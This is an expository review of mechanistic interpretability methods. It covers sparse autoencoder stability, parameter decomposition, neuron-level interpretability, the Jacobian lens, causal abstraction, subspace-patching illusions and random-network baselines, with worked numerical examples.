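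Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size is the right one by training eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They then inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions improve, the new latent has added missing information. If they get worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent should replace an old one.

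They found latents of both kinds. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing close to it. When this latent was active, the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher than on other text, and the smaller one's was 0.59 higher. The smaller dictionary was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents had no near match in it. The average error fell from 2.72 in the smallest dictionary to 1.14 in the largest, and was still falling at the last doubling in size.

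Larger dictionaries miss less, but their latents may not be atomic. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the dictionary directions of another sparse autoencoder. They broke down 49,152 latents into combinations of 2,304 simpler items, about four per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein became a combination of science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

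The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. The result also doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from these pieces, because a network that stored Einstein as a single item, close to other scientists and other Germans, might produce a similar decomposition. But the pieces closely resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on the network, which suggests that larger dictionaries contain compounds of what smaller ones list separately. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and aren't sure that canonical units exist.

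### How chance changes the parts

Researchers who settle on one size still face a problem with the random seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings, changing only the seed. They paired up the latents to make the two dictionaries agree as well as possible. They counted two paired latents as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

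The two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, each had about 32,000 latents and shared 42% of them. The two for Llama 3 8B each had 131,000 latents and shared 30%. Training more autoencoders produced matches for more latents, but only slowly. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run.

Many of these latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are as easy to interpret as the rest. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the second run detected short groups of characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed the country-name latent and had no sign that anything was missing.

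The percentages depend heavily on the kind of autoencoder. Earlier researchers, using an older design that penalises activations, had reported that more than 90% of latents recurred in small dictionaries for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with that design than with newer ones that cap the number of active latents. Agreement rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries. Researchers need larger dictionaries for completeness, but enlarging a dictionary moves its latents further from the other two parts of the canonical ideal.

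Researchers can also overlook the problem. Another team had matched latents well between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which probably helped the latents match.

A larger study gives a better idea of what the orphans are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

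Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable latents are active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Their automatically generated descriptions contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

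Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region of the space of activations. Suppose that in one run three latents point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and that in a second run three latents point along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

These three are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in the first run and one in the second is 2/3, just under the 0.7 cut-off, so the comparison would count all six as orphans.

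This makes the instability less alarming, since the runs have more in common than a count of matching latents would show. But the reproducible unit is the space, which has no natural label. The unstable latents also spread over roughly 60% as many dimensions as the layer has, and any two spaces of that size would overlap to some extent.

### Consistency as a design goal

One response is to require autoencoders to learn similar latents in different runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, want researchers to measure this agreement routinely. They propose matching the latents of different runs and averaging the similarity of the matched pairs, so that identical dictionaries would score 1. With suitable design choices, they reached 0.80 on activations from a language model. The better two dictionaries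 agreed, the more similar the descriptions of their latents were.

Researchers who publish a list of parts should report how many would reappear in a second run. Favoring stable parts also seems to reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most, and built a new dictionary from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

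Disagreement between runs is good evidence that at least one of them hasn't found the network's own parts, but agreement alone isn't enough to show that they have. A team aiming for consistency could get a perfect score by always using the same seed. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, gives the same directions every time from the same data, and these can be just as hard to interpret as neurons. Song and colleagues tested their score on artificial data whose true parts they knew, and found that more consistent dictionaries recovered those parts better. Nobody can run that check on a language model, because its true parts aren't known. Plausible labels can't replace the check, since Gerasimov and colleagues note that latents can get them even when the network has random weights.

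### Splitting the weights

Some researchers think the problem is decomposing activations at all. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose a model represents an elephant as the point (3, 1), meaning 3 for size and 1 for greyness, and later parts of the model use the facts that the animal is large, grey and an elephant. A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild the activation as a sum, so it can use either the elephant direction or the size and greyness directions. If all three are active at full strength, they add up to (6, 2), twice the original activation. No choice of dictionary size or sparsity penalty λ solves this, because the autoencoder has to choose between descriptions that the model uses together.

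Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and their colleagues developed it in two papers in 2025. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see why the method makes all these demands. Suppose the layer doubles the first number and triples the second. Its weights can be split like this:

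$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

They can also be split like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\\-1&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits add up correctly, and each of their components is simple, meaning that it reads one direction and writes one direction. But on the input (1, 0), the first split needs only the component that doubles, while the second needs both of its components, which output (1, 1) and (1, −1) and add up to the correct (2, 0). If the layer's inputs usually contain one nonzero number at a time, the demand for few components favours the first split, which matches what the layer does. Without the demand for simplicity, it would be best not to split the matrix at all, since the whole matrix is a single component that works on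 every input.

In theory, this would remove several of the anomalies seen with sparse autoencoders. If the components add up exactly to the weights, they account for the whole network, whereas an autoencoder always leaves a reconstruction error. The components don't have to reconstruct an activation together, so the model could use one for elephants and others for size and greyness on the same input. Sharkey suggests that the method also lets us define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, which makes the mechanism the fundamental unit.

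In a comment on Sharkey's essay, Adam Shai asked why decomposing weights should be so different from decomposing activations. He rewrote Sharkey's passage about parameter decomposition, replacing "parameter" with "activation", and it read just as well. In his version, a mechanism was a circuit of decomposed activations. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition does keep most of the older ideas, but is meant to solve their anomalies and should make terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

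As Shai's rewriting suggests, defining features by mechanisms helps only if mechanisms are better defined than features. Weights have the advantage of staying fixed, while a set of activations depends on which texts a researcher collected. But researchers using the method still have to decide how much they value having few components against having simple ones, which is uncomfortably close to choosing λ. The 2025 demonstrations were also on toy networks, and success on a network small enough to check by hand is little evidence of how the components of a large language model would look.

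### The return of the neuron

All these methods start from the belief that individual neurons are too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argued that this belief was a mistake.

The best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first noticed the problem. At first, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

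Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron because they run out of neurons, the small versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons responded to broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This was a fair test of superposition, and its prediction failed in this network. The result also makes it awkward to define a feature as whatever a large enough network would give a neuron to, because the things that get their own neurons keep changing as networks grow.

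The essay also reinterprets the first published example of superposition, the car signal spread over dog neurons in *Zoom In*. If the network were storing the signal there, later neurons would have to read it out. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. The car example was the only one of its kind the team showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

This doesn't refute superposition, which researchers have produced in toy models built for the purpose. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can separate some of the original InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Cammarata agrees that the original's deep layers are messy but disputes the cause. Separating a neuron's two meanings with an autoencoder doesn't show why the neuron had both.

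The evidence for language models is weaker. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in such models. About 7% have two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI explained a far smaller share of the neurons in GPT-2. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variation in activity for 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

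The gap between the two figures doesn't measure progress, because having one main job is a looser standard than having a short description that predicts most of a neuron's activity. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these weak responses adds jobs, as does a stricter view of what counts as one thing. Some apparent second jobs were mistakes by the tool, which looked only at earlier text and missed that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

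The essay's treatment of the remaining mixtures raises a more serious worry. Cammarata attributes most of them to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy" and then detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This story is convincing, but a chain of associations can connect almost anything, so a critic could say that the idea explains every possible neuron. Cammarata can answer by watching neurons during training, because the story would have been wrong if the neuron had detected "do it yourself" before "diy".

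### Testing single neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay in November with more systematic tests of one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, known as experts. When the team, which included Cammarata, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so weak activations matter little, at least on average.

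The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was made easier by using random text as the alternative. A passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. A more demanding test simulated a neuron token by token from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would have been unlikely if the descriptions were vague or right only by luck.

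Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second role related to tornadoes. They therefore ask how many distinct roles a neuron plays in the circuits it belongs to, rather than whether all the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had either only one role or one role that was much more important than the others.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, another interpretability lab, had already weakened the case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through neurons. Sparsity was a major reason for training autoencoders. Neurons also need no extra training, and everyone who downloads the same model gets the same ones.

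In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Goodfire by repeating the sparsity test on 23 open models. The group measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose in every family the group compared.

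| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also pointed out that Goodfire's figure left out a block of neurons that is active for every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with about 8% in the original test. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The group hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

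None of this contradicts Cammarata's main claim, which is about whether each neuron has a clear job, but it does limit how useful the claim is. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, an account of one token would mention 286,000 neurons, and a reader would still need to know how they combine. Most of the work of explaining complicated behaviour would remain after the neurons were labelled.

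Another reply is to test on text that should be harder to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset is a good reason to take this seriously. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than they could by reading the prompt. An account of neurons that works on ordinary text might not meet this standard where interpretability would be most useful.

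### The Jacobian lens

People often want to know what a model is representing at some point, regardless of which neurons are responsible. Anthropic's team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this purpose in a 2026 paper on what it calls a model's workspace. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives how much one number later in the network would change if an earlier number changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Researchers can then multiply the activation at an intermediate layer by the averaged table to see which words that activation pushes the model towards.

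Suppose that, on average, each unit of activation in some direction raises the score of "Texas" by 1.5 and that of "Paris" by 0.1. For an activation of 2, the lens would give "Texas" a score of 3 and "Paris" a score of 0.2, so it would report "Texas" even if the model answered "Austin" and the word "Texas" never appeared.

Averaging is also the weak point, because some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations at each layer into clusters and make a separate table for each cluster. They then combine the tables with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, this version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

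A concept that the lens reads out differs as a unit from a latent or a weight component because we define it by its effect on later words, not by where the network stores it. The lens does not require training a dictionary, so the random seed matters much less. However, it represents every concept as tokens. A model might use a concept that has no token, and the lens could then show only the tokens closest to it.

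The lens can also help researchers interpret neurons, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the lens to read these vectors for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Those inputs make it look polysemantic, but its output has a single effect, which is to add "John". An earlier automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

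Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. The facts they studied depended on many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to those facts. In a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons for practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

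These results support Goodfire, but they also show that judgments about neurons depend heavily on the criterion used. The John neuron has two roles when judged by what activates it but only one when judged by what it contributes.

### One right unit, or several?

The hope for canonical units rests on the assumption that every variable a network uses is a direction and that each one stands for a single understandable thing. If so, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith points out that these are separate claims. A network's atomic variables could correspond to nothing people would recognise, in which case researchers might find all of them without being able to understand them.

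The evidence is now fairly strong that sparse autoencoders don't produce such a list. One may still exist, and Barez and colleagues count what they call the ontology question among the field's open problems. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) proposes that parts belong together if training strengthens or removes them together. This would give researchers a basis for drawing boundaries that doesn't depend on what they find easy to label. The essay presents the proposal as an incomplete sketch and says the hard part is working out where one circuit ends and another begins.

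One unit probably won't suit every purpose. Biologists use genes, cells and organs without treating any one of them as the only correct unit. A researcher can use the J-lens to check whether a model is representing the concept of Texas. But changing one ability without affecting others requires knowing which weights produce it, which a list of concepts doesn't show.

But researchers can also use "it depends on the question" to excuse any result. Leask and colleagues reasonably advise choosing the dictionary that suits the task, yet two teams with the same task and dictionary size can still get dictionaries that share fewer than half of their latents. Biologists who choose to study cells don't have this problem, and they know how their units are related, so a finding about a gene can explain something about a cell. Interpretability researchers have only begun to work out such relations. Stitching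 can match some latents in a large dictionary with those they replace in a small one, and the J-lens can translate a neuron's output into words. Nobody has yet shown how the components of a large model's weights would correspond to either.

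## Can an explanation be shown to be the right one?

Researchers who agreed on the parts of a network could still explain its behaviour differently, and each could show that their explanation matches what the network does. Showing that one explanation fits does not rule out the others, which is the problem of identifiability.

A small logic circuit illustrates the difference. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An engineer could build it from an "either" gate and a "not both" gate, with a final gate that outputs 1 when both of these do. Another design uses a "first only" gate and a "second only" gate, with a final gate that outputs 1 when at least one of them does.

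| Inputs | Either | Not both | Output, design 1 | First only | Second only | Output, design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designs produce identical outputs, so telling them apart requires looking inside. On the input (1, 0), forcing either early gate of design 1 to 0 changes the output to 0. In design 2, forcing the "second only" gate to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. Researchers rely heavily on ablation and patching because such interventions can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

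But a neural network has no labelled gates, so the researcher has to decide which activations correspond to which gate, and that decision reintroduces much of the ambiguity.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, whereas researchers normally stop after finding one promising circuit.

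They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran each circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, requiring each neuron's reading to follow from the readings of the neurons that feed it. They found 45,543 consistent readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

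Then they worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They took two algorithms for XOR and tried every way of matching the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. A match counted only if copying values from one run to another always had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a researcher who had tested only one of the algorithms would have reported a flawless result, whichever one it was.

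The totals overstate the problem a little. Circuits that differ by one connection count as separate circuits, and many of the explanations differ in where a step happens rather than in what the steps are. But the ambiguity almost always remained when Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other small networks and logic functions. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Both figures are undercounts because the team skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network. Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one candidate.

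It is unclear what this implies for language models. When the team trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models perform many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations. But larger networks had more explanations, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Although nobody can run an exhaustive search on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found two circuits of different sizes that both closely matched its behaviour on the name task, without trying to find every such circuit.

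### Matching a network to an algorithm

The test in the second search comes from causal abstraction, the most careful attempt so far to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables that holds under interventions. If a researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change to the network's activations, both must give the same output.

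A task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works. The network receives four items and has to answer yes if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. Given red, red, blue, green, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. One possible algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches. If we replace its value with the one from another input, where the first pair doesn't match, the algorithm treats both pairs as non-matching and answers yes. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network, copying over the activations that are supposed to hold this variable. If the network also answers yes, the swap is a success. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

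The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually describe the activations in new coordinates before they swap anything. A reversible function φ converts a layer's activations into these coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse of φ converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, automatically adjusts φ until the swaps succeed as often as possible. Researchers normally allow only linear functions, in practice rotations or reflections of the axes. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it.

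They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
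5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

None of these assumptions is outlandish for a language model, though the second and third can fail. Together they explain the result. Each input produces a different activation in a layer, so a complicated enough φ can identify the input, map it to the value the algorithm would compute, and put that value in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse of φ only has to return an activation that produces the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The function φ is then computing the algorithm itself, so we learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score.

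Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a function can be found in practice, since the proof shows only that it exists. They used a version of the name task, in which a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, including untrained copies with random weights. With a non-linear φ, the accuracy on the untrained copies reached 100%. The theorem assumes that the model can do the task, and these copies can't, so the experimental result goes beyond the theorem.

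With linear functions the result was much more sensible. As the largest model trained, the accuracy of the linear match rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that restricting φ to linear functions makes the test informative again. But researchers have good evidence that some networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear test would miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled rule for how complicated φ may be. People who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it. A successful linear match is also weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, since the method assumes it. Even the linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

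Any researcher can also apply another restriction, which is to require that the mapping work on inputs that differ in kind from those it was fitted to. Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm should at least show this. When the team tested the learned φ on names that weren't in its training data, the accuracy was low. It had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem.

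### A patch that works for the wrong reason

The theorem does not apply to linear functions, but they can mislead in another way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patching along a single direction, where the researcher changes one weighted combination of the neurons and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Their simplest example has one input and three hidden neurons. The first and third neurons copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron's activation plus the third's, and the first neuron isn't connected to the output. The network therefore passes its input to the output through the third neuron. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives activations of (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

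Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activation along this direction is 0.71 for the input 1 and 3.54 for the input 5. To make up the difference, the patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, so the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, so the patch looks successful, but the third neuron, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The chosen direction combines what Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected neuron, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, and a dormant neuron, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching along this direction lets the variation in the disconnected neuron activate the dormant one, which changes the output through a route that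 the network doesn't normally use.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name task. They looked at a block of neurons between the heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the name movers that use it. Wang and colleagues had not given this block a significant part in the circuit. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the block that seemed to carry the position of the names, and another in the residual stream for comparison. Then they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

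| Patched part | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

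At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name. The direction in the block loses most of its effect when the researcher takes out the part that can't influence anything, which is an odd way for a real carrier of information to behave. It is odder still that one direction in the block should have a large effect when patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there the team removed the part that the main name-moving heads don't read.)

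New inputs wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the team had already tested the directions on different names, objects and sentence templates. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in it that changed the model's behaviour, and the effect was even stronger. They expect misleading directions in most blocks of neurons that lie between two communicating parts of a model. This would explain why, in research on editing facts, changing a block's weights can alter what a model says about the Eiffel Tower even if the block doesn't seem to store the fact.

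### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as ordinary discoveries about representations that are spread over many neurons. They argue that a network's activations will naturally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may have a disconnected part.

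They tried to show this with the three-neuron network. The third neuron obviously carries the input, so its direction, (0, 0, 1), should pass the test. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full change. The test therefore appears to reject the one direction that everybody agrees is right.

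However, this figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction, as Makelov and colleagues define it, uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), which makes the patched activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output the full 5. Rescaling therefore makes the direction look better, whereas Wu and colleagues expected it to look even worse. This doesn't vindicate the test, because the misleading direction would now pass as well. The example is too small to show whether the test works, because the network outputs a single number. Only one direction affects that output, and any direction turns into that one when its disconnected part is removed and its length is restored.

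Wu and colleagues' other objections hold up better. The direction in the block flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure because they had seen accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. They also point out that the percentage of preference removed can be misleading. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, half the preference is gone but the behaviour hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a circuit usually contribute to the same task, and that three parts with an effect of this size would change the answer. In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues are surely right that each direction should be fitted to many pairs and tested on others.

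The two groups agree about nearly all the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too got about 4% in the block of neurons and 70% in the residual stream. The groups disagree about what one can conclude from a successful patch. A direction that changes the model's answers is useful for controlling the model, whatever route its effect takes. But the whole-block result is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally keep the position of a name in that block. Lin and Liu state the general point in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026): "Validation is not identification." A successful patch shows what changed, but inferring the mechanism requires further assumptions, such as that the patch opened no new route.

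Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the faithful direction and the misleading one is artificial in the three-neuron network, because the two swap roles if we describe the hidden layer with a different set of axes. Wu and colleagues similarly note that *x* − *x* + *x* equals *x*, so a network that copies its input can also be said to copy it twice and cancel one copy. Makelov and colleagues think GPT-2 is different, because a change of axes there would have to mix a block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. That is reasonable, but it means that whether a direction counts as faithful or misleading depends partly on which parts of the model we consider natural, and researchers don't agree on that.

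### Networks that have learned nothing

A blunter check is to run the whole method on a network that has nothing to explain. It is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. A scan covers so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for that.

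*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, including the failures of saliency maps and probes on randomised networks. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produce latents that look interpretable. Circuit searches have also found explanations in small random networks, and Sutter and colleagues' untrained Pythia models are another example.

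These results don't show that the methods find nothing in trained networks. They show that a plausible explanation, or a high score, isn't enough to prove that training put anything there. The obvious remedy is to compare the two. The researcher applies the method to the real network and gets a score, then applies it to *B* copies with randomised weights. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the real one, the chance of a result this good from a random network is at most about

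$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

*Dead Salmons* applies this to probes. For each layer of BERT, it trains a probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from that layer's activations. Every probe did far better than guessing, which would usually count as a clean result, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

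This happens because a random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so a probe can still learn which scrambled pattern goes with "dreadful". The information was already in the review. A comparison with guessing credits the network with that information, so we need a comparison with a random network to measure only what the training added.

Sometimes training does add something. Researchers had reported that language models contain a rough map of the world, because a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In Pythia 160M, the word vectors at the model's input already account for about 45% of the variation in location. The figure falls to about 38% after these vectors pass through layers with random weights. In the trained model it rises slightly instead, and by the last layers the difference from the random versions is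 far too large to be chance. These results support a more modest version of the claim, since most of the map is present before the model has computed anything.

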